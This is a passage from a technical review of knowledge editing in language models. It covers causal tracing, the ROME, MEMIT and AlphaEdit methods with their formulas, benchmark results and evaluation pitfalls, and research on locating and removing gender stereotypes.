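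The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing alone explained 1.6 percent. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so most of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the poor results of editing the last layer. Scores varied little among the other layers, which left little for tracing to explain.

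The researchers' other experiments largely deal with this worry. They added three editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like change over several layers, and fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the weight changes, applied to either one layer or five. They also suspected that inserting a false fact was the wrong test, so they tried five versions of the problem. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the aims were:

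- **Error injection:** make the model answer "Sweden".
- **Tracing reversal:** make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less likely.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" even more likely.
- **Fact forcing:** make it answer "Spain" despite noise on the university's name.

Across these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variance remained unexplained.

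The link was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing has no practical use, but like causal tracing, it uses a noisy subject and targets the true answer. Amplification also targets the true answer but showed no such link, so the researchers attribute the difference to the noise. Even for fact forcing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer.

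The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, a different localization method, and facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Both models are small by current standards, and all the prompts were short English statements.

Causal tracing still had some value for editing because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But the researchers couldn't use it to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact.

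### Why an edit can work away from the trace

One explanation is that tracing measures where information flows, not where the weights store it. Hase and colleagues favour a version of this view, that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. If this explanation is right, a trace should change when the information takes a different route, even if the fact and the weights stay the same. The Eiffel Tower examples fit this prediction well.

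*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. The effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of the rules, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances. The paper takes this to mean that the model stores the different forms in different layers, but differences in wording might explain some of the gap. If these results are typical, researchers should be careful about using traces to infer where a model stores knowledge at all.

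Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit can override information from earlier or later layers. This would explain why edits work at many layers, and it implies that the old fact should remain in the model. The new answer may also take an unusual path through the network. In an example from Benz and colleagues, the unedited GPT-2 XL's top prediction for Elon Musk's birthplace became "South", for South Africa, at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top prediction by layer 24.

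Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether the old fact survives an edit. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, then trained masks that set 4.5 to 15.3 percent of the weights in an edited layer to zero. Each mask had to work for many edits. On edits not seen in training, the masks made the model prefer the old answer again in 68 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and editing method.

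The mask deletes weights without restoring the original ones, so the old answers must still have been available in the rest of the network. This is strong evidence that ROME and MEMIT often suppress a fact without erasing it. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 4.5 percent for the original facts and 87 percent for the ones edited with ROME. Holmov and colleagues found that later attention layers attend too much to the edited signal, which suppresses the old fact.

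A third possibility is that the model stores the same fact in several places. Restoring any one copy could then bring the answer back, even though damaging one copy might do little harm. Facts learned in training should also be harder to disrupt than facts inserted at one layer, and *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts survive further training less well than original ones. Leaving the edited layer out of that training helps preserve the edited facts, whereas which layers are trained matters less for the original ones. The paper suggests that training spreads a fact over many layers while an edit concentrates it in one.

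These explanations are compatible. Redundant storage alone can't explain why editing one layer is enough to change the answer, because the other copies should still supply the old answer. Redundancy and overriding together explain both why the edit works and why the old fact survives.

If overriding is easy, a successful edit is also poor evidence that a researcher has found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a single fact. Earlier work had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, and adding a simple steering vector to those heads made the model more truthful. Doing the same at random heads had much less effect.

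Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets did about as well as the selected ones, which suggests that the selected heads' apparent advantage came largely from a weak editing method. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked as well as fine-tuning across the model, and none of those five had looked important in the original search.

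### Replies and other ways to choose a layer

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied that localization can help if it identifies the right mechanism. They looked for the feed-forward layers that add facts to the subject's vector, not the later components that extract an answer. They trained classifiers to read the sports of 1,567 athletes from the model's internal states, and picked the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. For CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories, they looked for feed-forward layers that affected the output through the extraction components.

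They then fine-tuned only the fact-lookup layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and, for comparison, the same number of parameters in places chosen by causal tracing. The edits changed the sport that the models associated with selected athletes, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, a format not used for the edits. Fine-tuning the fact-lookup layers gave the best results by a wide margin.

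They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. Models edited at traced locations recovered as much as 63 percent of the answers they had been edited to forget, compared with about 20 percent for models with fact-lookup edits. This is good evidence that the fact-lookup edits damaged the stored information and didn't just block its retrieval. The advantage of fact-lookup edits mostly disappeared when the task was to replace one sport with golf for every athlete who played it.

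This is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but they judged edits by whether they held up in new formats and after retraining. An edit can get a high rewrite score without passing either test. These tougher tests seem more relevant to removing a stereotype, since an edit that only blocks one route to the old association could fail when someone rewords the prompt.

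A simpler approach is to find one layer that works for nearly every fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. For LLaMA2-7B on CounterFact, accuracy was 100 percent with the best layer for each fact and 99.95 percent with the single layer.

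The gap was larger for GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the figures were 89 and 83 percent. Choosing the layer by causal tracing gave only 69 percent there. Datta and colleagues propose an estimate based on gradients that takes less compute than editing at every layer. The gradients measure how sensitive the old and new answers are to each layer's weights.

Some evidence is more favorable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger average indirect effects also gave better edits. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma3 succeeded only slightly more often at traced layers (95.2 percent) than at the last three layers (94.8 percent). Choosing layers separately for each input gave 96.0 percent. Average traces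 may well identify a useful region, as they did for ROME, even if the trace for a single fact gives little information about where to edit it.

Papers differ in how they choose which layers to edit. The editing method *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to select a block of six layers in each model. In Qwen3, training the model to follow instructions moved the layer with the strongest traced effect from 8 to 14. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) also ran traces, but chose its layers by measuring how well edits worked.

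### Do other kinds of learning have a place?

Nearly all of this work concerns facts. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared facts with four other things a model can learn: new words for existing concepts, rules about when to respond in a certain way, cause-and-effect rules, and procedures with several steps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 25 invented items of each kind using LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains small additions to them. They placed these additions either in all 32 layers or in eight neighbouring layers near the start, middle or end of the network.

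The tests measured whether the model had learned an item, including in new wordings, and whether it could apply what it had learned to new cases. The table gives accuracy for the best group of eight layers, with accuracy for all layers in brackets.

| Kind of learning | Best eight layers | Learned, % | Transferred, % |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New word | Early | 97.2 (99.7) | 40.6 (84.9) |
| New fact | Late | 52.1 (89.6) | 63.1 (82.0) |
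| Behavioural rule | Middle | 88.0 (94.0) | 90.4 (94.2) |
| Cause and effect | Middle | 98.5 (100.0) | 68.0 (80.2) |
| Procedure | Middle | 75.6 (82.7) | 62.4 (68.7) |

For behavioural rules, the best layers to train depend on the aim. Training the late layers taught the model the responses slightly better, at 93.1 percent, but training the middle layers made it much better at withholding a response when the rule didn't apply. Training fewer layers also reduced spillover in some other kinds of learning. After early-layer training on new words, the model correctly handled 68.0 percent of test prompts that resembled the training examples but where the learned meaning shouldn't apply, compared with 39.7 percent after training all layers.

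Early layers learned only 32.4 percent of the new facts, which is surprising next to the work on editing, because *Moir* puts the tracing peak for the same model at layer 4. LoRA trains new associations from examples, while ROME computes a change to one matrix for one fact, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. They suggest that the best layer depends on both how the model is changed and what it has to learn.

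Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment with four other models. Late layers transferred facts better than early ones in all five models, although some other patterns were less consistent. The kind of learning explained 25.0 percent of the variation in the overall profiles, and the choice of model explained 34.2 percent. They tuned the amount of training only on Llama, which may have exaggerated the differences between models. None of their five tasks involved a social association, so the late-layer result for facts may not apply to stereotypes.

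## Rewriting a fact in a language model

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the matrix it changes as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s about how a matrix can store pairs of vectors. Many later methods build on ROME.

### A matrix that stores pairs

Let *W* be the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. It turns a vector *k* of neuron activations into the vector *v* that the layer adds to the residual stream:

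$$Wk = v$$

Here the key *k* is the whole list of activations at one token, rather than the weight vector of a single neuron, as it was in the account of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", *k* represents the tower, and the value *v* is the information the layer adds about it.

One matrix can hold many pairs. In the simplest case, the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then

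$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

returns exactly $v_j$ when it receives $k_j$, because the product of $k_j$ with every other key is zero. But a space has room for only so many directions at right angles, so real keys overlap and their values interfere. The best a matrix can do then is to minimise the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, where the columns of *K* are the keys and the columns of *V* are their values. The solution satisfies $WC = VK^\top$, with $C = KK^\top$. ROME assumes that training has left the layer's weights at roughly this solution, although nobody trained them for it.

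Suppose someone wants to add a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$. The obvious way is to add a matrix that corrects the output for $k_*$ alone, but this also shifts the output for every other key that overlaps with $k_*$. Meng and colleagues therefore look for a matrix $\hat W$ that gives exactly $v_*$ for the new key and otherwise keeps the total error as small as possible. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint, the condition for the best matrix becomes $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and so

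$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the old matrix gives. The denominator is a number that scales the correction so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ holds exactly. $C^{-1}$ reduces the change along directions that are common among existing keys. Nobody has a list of the model's keys, so ROME estimates $C$ from 100,000 activation vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia text.

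The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Despite this simple structure, it can alter every number in the weight matrix.

### How ROME finds the key and the value

To change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model, ROME first computes the key. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", reads the activations at the last token of the name in the chosen layer, and averages them. The random texts help the edit work in different contexts. Without them, ROME's overall score in one test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

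Next comes the value. ROME searches for a vector *z* that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z\big[o_* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[x \mid p']\big)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's probability with *z* in place and *P* is its ordinary probability. $o_*$ is the new answer, *p* is the prompt about the tower's location, and $x_j$ is one of *N* random texts placed before it. The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more likely. The second measures how far the model's predictions for *p′*, "Eiffel Tower is a", have moved from the original ones, so that the edit changes the tower's location without changing what kind of thing it is. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights. The best *z* becomes $v_*$, and the formula above then gives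 the new matrix. Only this last step is closed-form, because finding $v_*$ takes a small optimisation. The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card.

Causal tracing results were one reason to edit the feed-forward layer rather than attention, although Hase and colleagues showed that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for a given fact. The feed-forward layer also suits the formula because it computes each token's output from that token's vector alone.

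Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of one late attention layer in GPT-2 XL, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The model then completed the original prompt with "Rome", but when they prompted it for what the Eiffel Tower is, it still generated text describing the tower as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it generated text describing the tower as the symbol of Rome. The comparison doesn't cleanly test whether attention is a worse place to edit, because the editing method changed along with the location.

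### Thousands of facts at once

ROME's formula handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the main mathematical difference is that ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts the least-squares compromise between old and new pairs. Stack the new keys in $K_1$ and the new values in $V_1$. The change to the matrix is then

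$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \big(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

*R* contains the errors the old matrix makes on the new facts. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. This constant is typically 15,000.

MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, to keep the change to each layer small. For each fact, it first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that state, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each edit alters the input to later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer.

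The target hidden state in this procedure also includes attention's contribution, but the feed-forward weights must produce the whole change. PMET, a later method, addresses this mismatch while still editing only the feed-forward weights. Liu and colleagues describe it as considering both attention and feed-forward information during the optimisation, which gives a more precise feed-forward output to write into the weights.

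With MEMIT, protecting old facts competes with inserting new ones, and the damage can build up over successive rounds of editing. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, built on top of MEMIT, restricts the change to directions that preserved keys hardly use. Let $K_0$ be a matrix of keys to preserve, which in practice come from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, discards those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and stacks the rest in a matrix $\hat U$. The projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ removes everything from a change that would act on the preserved keys:

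$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Here Δ can be any change at all. The best change of this kind is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts from earlier rounds and the identity matrix *I* comes from a penalty on large changes. The method needs to compute *P* only once per model. Its guarantee would be exact if the eigenvalues it keeps were exactly zero, but they are only small. It also covers only the keys in the sample, and only the output of the edited layer.

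### The scores on CounterFact

The usual test for all three methods is CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false facts to insert. One places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Each record has two paraphrases of the prompt and about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the true answer is the same.

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one, and the paraphrase score is the same measure for the reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbour prompts where the true answer is still more likely than the new one.

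| Model and number of edits | Method | Efficacy, % | Paraphrase, % | Neighbourhood, % |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL, one | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in batches of 100 | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
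| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

ROME was an advance for single edits in 2022. Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change affected neighbours less than plain fine-tuning did, with a neighbourhood score of 70.3, but its paraphrase score was only 48.7. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with this limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

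ROME did well up to 10 successive edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits, the model had lost the old facts without learning the new ones. All three scores were close to 50 percent, which is about chance because each score compares only two answers.

In Llama 3, AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score was far above MEMIT's but still more than 20 points below the unedited model's. A guarantee for a sample of preserved keys evidently doesn't protect close neighbours of the edited subjects.

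### When the model has to write the answer

These scores show which of two answers is more likely, not what the edited model writes. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what edited models write, using QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from existing question-answering tests. They took questions that a model had got wrong, inserted the right answers one at a time, and asked again. With Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 96 percent under the usual editing tests.

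To find out why, they replaced the shortcuts in those tests one by one, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. The figures for a refined version of ROME show how much each shortcut was worth:

| Change to the test | Score afterwards, % |
|---|---:|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 |
| Add ordinary task instructions to the prompt | 93.0 |
| Let the model continue from its own words, not from the correct ones | 85.1 |
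| Have another model judge the whole answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6 |

The second change removes teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before testing each later one. With teacher forcing, a model that would have gotten the first token wrong can still get later tokens right.

The last change lowered scores the most. Earlier tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they didn't measure what came next. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In other cases the model followed the right answer with something false. Some of this may have little to do with editing, since a model without chat training often keeps writing after it has answered. But that can't be the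 whole explanation, because ROME scored only 58.5 percent in the chat-trained Llama 2.

CounterFact is poorly suited to catching such failures. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of its 20,877 targets are a single token under LLaMA's tokenizer. For these targets, teacher forcing supplies no earlier tokens of the answer, and the model has little chance to go wrong partway through.

### What else should change, and what shouldn't

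A new fact usually has consequences. If Lionel Messi moves to another team, he probably also plays in another league and may live in another country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects and built a test of about 5,000 edits around them. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The test then checks six things:

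- Prince is now also Carminowe's sibling.
- Questions about the professions of Prince's siblings take Carminowe into account.
- So do questions about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- The edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still his sister.
- His mother hasn't changed.

Cohen and colleagues tried three popular editing methods on five models. The methods were good at changing the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. The best scores came from a method that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights, although it also had plenty of room for improvement.

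The associative-memory formula explains part of this. ROME writes a new value for Prince's key. Carminowe has a different key, and the edit is designed to change the values for other keys as little as possible. Questions about the founder of Paisley Park Records don't contain Prince's name either, so the model has to work out who the founder is before the edit can take effect, and by then it may have passed the edited layer.

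A model seems to generate the consequences of an edit more easily when they start from the edited subject. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings.

The same mechanism can also change other facts about the subject. The key for Marco Reus is usually the same whether the question is about his citizenship or his wife, so the new value that ROME writes for it feeds into both answers. Liu and colleagues call the resulting errors over-generalisation. The second term in ROME's objective should limit these errors, but it covers only one prompt per subject and doesn't always succeed. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft had developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

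AlphaEdit's projection isn't designed to solve this problem. It protects the keys of other subjects, while over-generalisation happens at the edited subject's own key.

Liu and colleagues instead moved the edit to a later point in the computation. Their method, RETS, changes a middle-to-late feed-forward layer at the last token of the relation, after the model has processed both the subject and the relation. On its own, this caused the reverse problem, in which the edit spread to other subjects with the same relation, so they added a term that ties the edit to one subject. RETS beat existing methods by more than 30 percent on a new test of whether the subject's other relations stay the same, and remained competitive on older tests. They built it for single edits, so these results don't show whether it would still work after thousands of them.

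### Many edits in a row

Maintaining a model by editing would mean making new edits on top of old ones for years. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) simulated this by editing GPT-J one fact at a time. Neighbourhood scores fell steadily with both ROME and MEMIT, but the model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

Yang and colleagues found much worse results when they required models to write out their answers. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT got at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions right. They also failed nearly all the unrelated questions, so the edits had ruined their general ability to answer questions. A version of fine-tuning did best, with an average of 40.5 percent. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module and leaves the original weights alone, preserved the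 unrelated answers perfectly but got only about 2 percent of the edited questions right.

Larger batches helped MEMIT. Even so, no method that could edit in batches reached 30 percent for 1,000 edits in Llama-3-8b.

AlphaEdit wasn't among the methods in that comparison. Fang and colleagues reported that it preserved Llama 3's performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, whereas older methods brought scores close to zero after 2,000. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated and extended this work. At 2,000 edits, its efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores closely matched those Fang and colleagues had reported for all three of their models.

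At 5,000 edits, all three scores were again near chance, between 46 and 52 percent, in each of the four models tested. By 10,000 edits, efficacy was still near 48 percent in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, but it was 69 percent in Llama 3 8B and 98 percent in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't explain the recovery. It would be strange for further edits to other facts to restore thousands of lost ones, so the measurements at 5,000 may be wrong. The edits also damaged general abilities. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000.

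Editing results also depend on the architecture. AlphaEdit worked well in Qwen2.5 3B, with 99.8 percent efficacy and a neighbourhood score only four points below the unedited model's. This weakens the case Choe and colleagues made, based on tracing, for targeting attention in Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, efficacy reached only 45 percent. That model rescales the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may keep the calculated edit from having its intended effect. Editing also failed in Phi-3, but the scores were near chance even before editing, so the result is hard to interpret.

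Most worryingly, Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores matched those in the original paper. A fault in the text-generation code was part of the cause. After they replaced that code, the unedited models' consistency scores moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The researchers couldn't determine whether the remaining problem lay in the code or in the edits.

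By 2026, researchers could change which of two answers a compatible model finds more likely, for a single fact or a couple of thousand. They had no method that also made the model reliably write the new fact and apply its consequences without changing other facts about the subject. Work on the consequences continued, for instance in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). Someone who only needs a model to use a corrected fact may still do better to put it in the prompt.

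## Stereotypes in language models

ROME and its successors replace one answer with another, such as Paris with Rome. A stereotype has no single right answer to substitute. After "The lifeguard laughed because", a model assigns a higher probability to "he" than to "she". It does the same for mechanics and many other jobs, but the reverse for nurses. Edits to stereotypes therefore usually aim to equalise these probabilities across many subjects.

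Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, measured this tilt in LLaMA models. They used a list of professions that people had rated in two ways, from −1 for female to 1 for male. The factual rating $x_f$ reflects gender that is part of the word's meaning, as in "actress". The stereotype rating $x_s$ reflects what people merely associate with the job. "Lifeguard" has a factual rating of 0 and a stereotype rating of 0.6. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the probability of "she" from the probability of "he" to get *y*, and then fitted

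$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

In LLaMA 7B, $a_s$ was 0.235, $a_f$ was 0.320 and $b$ was 0.072. For the lifeguard, the formula predicts that "he" is about 21 percentage points more likely than "she". About 7 of those points come from $b$, a preference for "he" regardless of profession. The formula explains only half of the variation between prompts, but it suggests that the model responds to a stereotype about three-quarters as strongly as to the meaning of a word.

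### Where the tilt arises

Researchers were looking for the parts of a model that carry gender stereotypes before they used causal tracing to locate facts. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure one component's contribution, they kept the original prompt but gave that component the state it would have had with the altered prompt.

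To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and then changed the pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. This result probably makes the stereotype look more concentrated than it is. Many of the other heads had the opposite effect, so ten heads could match the net effect without accounting for all the individual effects. When they tested neurons on the profession prompts, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

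Limisiewicz and colleagues later ran causal tracing on LLaMA 7B, adding noise to the profession word and restoring feed-forward outputs. Their formula fitted best in layers 0 to 5 at the profession word and layers 18 to 25 at the last token. This resembles the route Geva and colleagues found for facts. The last few layers slightly counteracted the stereotype.

In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and race stereotypes in GPT-2 medium by adding noise to words such as "girls". Feed-forward layers had far more effect than attention in the lower layers of the network, with a peak at layer 5 for gender. At the token just before the stereotyped word, the upper layers mattered more. But their measure was the absolute gap in log probability between a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, so it also counted a preference against the stereotype as bias.

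Real stereotypes are often subtle, which makes them hard to isolate. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the model a strong artificial stereotype. They added a word for an invented country to the vocabulary and trained only that word's vectors, using 500 short paragraphs in which people from the country were, for example, always late. Then they asked the model 100 questions in two versions, one about the invented country and one about a real country such as Switzerland. For each attention head, they calculated how much its output favoured the stereotyped answer over the neutral one.

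Islam and colleagues copied the states of the top 30 heads from runs with the invented word into runs of Llama 3.2 3B without it. Another language model rated the stereotypes in the resulting text from 0 to 3, and the average rose from 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 2.00 when the invented word itself was used. These heads clearly influence how stereotyped the text is, but the method doesn't score feed-forward layers, so it can't show that the heads store the stereotype. Only about half of the top heads were also top heads when the researchers searched without the invented word. They take this to mean that injecting the word improves the search, but a newly trained word could also act through different heads than the model otherwise uses.

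### Projecting gender out of the weights

Limisiewicz and colleagues' editing method, DAMA, doesn't need a replacement answer. It removes the part of a feed-forward layer's output that predicts gender, in four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and save the key *k* that enters the layer's second matrix *W* at the last token.
2. For each prompt, search for the outputs that would make the model say "he", "she" and "they", much as ROME searches for a value.
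3. Use a regression method called partial least squares to find the directions in *Wk* that correlate most with those three outputs. Stack these directions as the columns of a matrix *B*.
4. Replace *W* with a version that can't produce anything along them:

$$\hat W = \big(I - B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top\big)W$$

Removing 256 directions from each of nine layers (21 to 29) in LLaMA 7B lowered $a_s$ from 0.235 to −0.005 on professions left out of the edit, and the general preference for "he" also disappeared. But $a_f$ fell from 0.320 to 0.038, so the model barely responded to gender that was part of a word's meaning.

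MEMIT, with a randomly chosen pronoun as the new answer for each prompt, lowered $a_s$ only to 0.209 on the unseen professions. A random target may not be the best way to use MEMIT, but the result makes sense because MEMIT changes the values for particular keys and preserves the others. That is useful for editing a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location, but it is a drawback when the association covers hundreds of professions.

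2DAMA, the successor to DAMA, is designed to remove stereotypes while preserving factual gender. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) compared how strongly each direction correlated with stereotypes and with factually gendered pairs such as "king" and "queen". In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few strong directions, while stereotypes were spread over many weak ones. At layer 26, 2DAMA erased 712 directions and preserved 12. If this pattern is general, language models represent stereotypes differently from gender that is part of a word's definition.

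Across the 12 edited layers, 2DAMA removed about 99 percent of the covariance with stereotypes but also 54 to 69 percent of the covariance with factual gender. Yet the influence of stereotypes on the model's predictions, $a_s$, only halved, from 0.244 to 0.119, while the influence of factual gender, $a_f$, fell from 0.322 to 0.206. The remaining influence of stereotypes may come through other layers or attention, or the directions found for one set of professions may not cover new ones.

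### Training networks to make the edit

BiasEdit, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains small editor networks to calculate a weight change. Each training example has three versions of a sentence: a stereotyped one $x_s$ ("Girls tend to be more soft than boys"), its opposite $x_a$ (with "determined") and a meaningless one $x_m$ (with "fish"). For a batch of examples, an editor *g* receives the gradient of a debiasing loss and returns a change to the second feed-forward matrix:

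$$\tilde W = W + g(\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_d)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_d = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\tilde W}(x_s)\,\|\,P_{\tilde W}(x_a)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\tilde W}(x_a)\,\|\,P_{\tilde W}(x_s)\big)$$

The debiasing loss is zero when the model assigns the same probabilities to the two meaningful sentences. A retention loss, $D_{\text{KL}}(P_W(x_m)\,\|\,P_{\tilde W}(x_m))$, penalises any change in the probabilities it assigns to the meaningless one. Training minimises the debiasing loss plus a weighted retention loss.

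Tracing had pointed mainly to the lower layers, but editing the first three blocks damaged the models more than editing the last three, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. So for stereotypes too, the traced layers were not the best to edit. The researchers edited the last two or three blocks in most models.

### Switching off attention heads

BiasGym removes the top-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero. For its main results, it combines this with a prompt that tells the model to explain any biased assumptions before answering. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average stereotype rating fell from 1.34 to 0.62 with the prompt alone and to 0.38 with both. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 1.49 to 0.83 with the prompt alone and to 0.73 with both.

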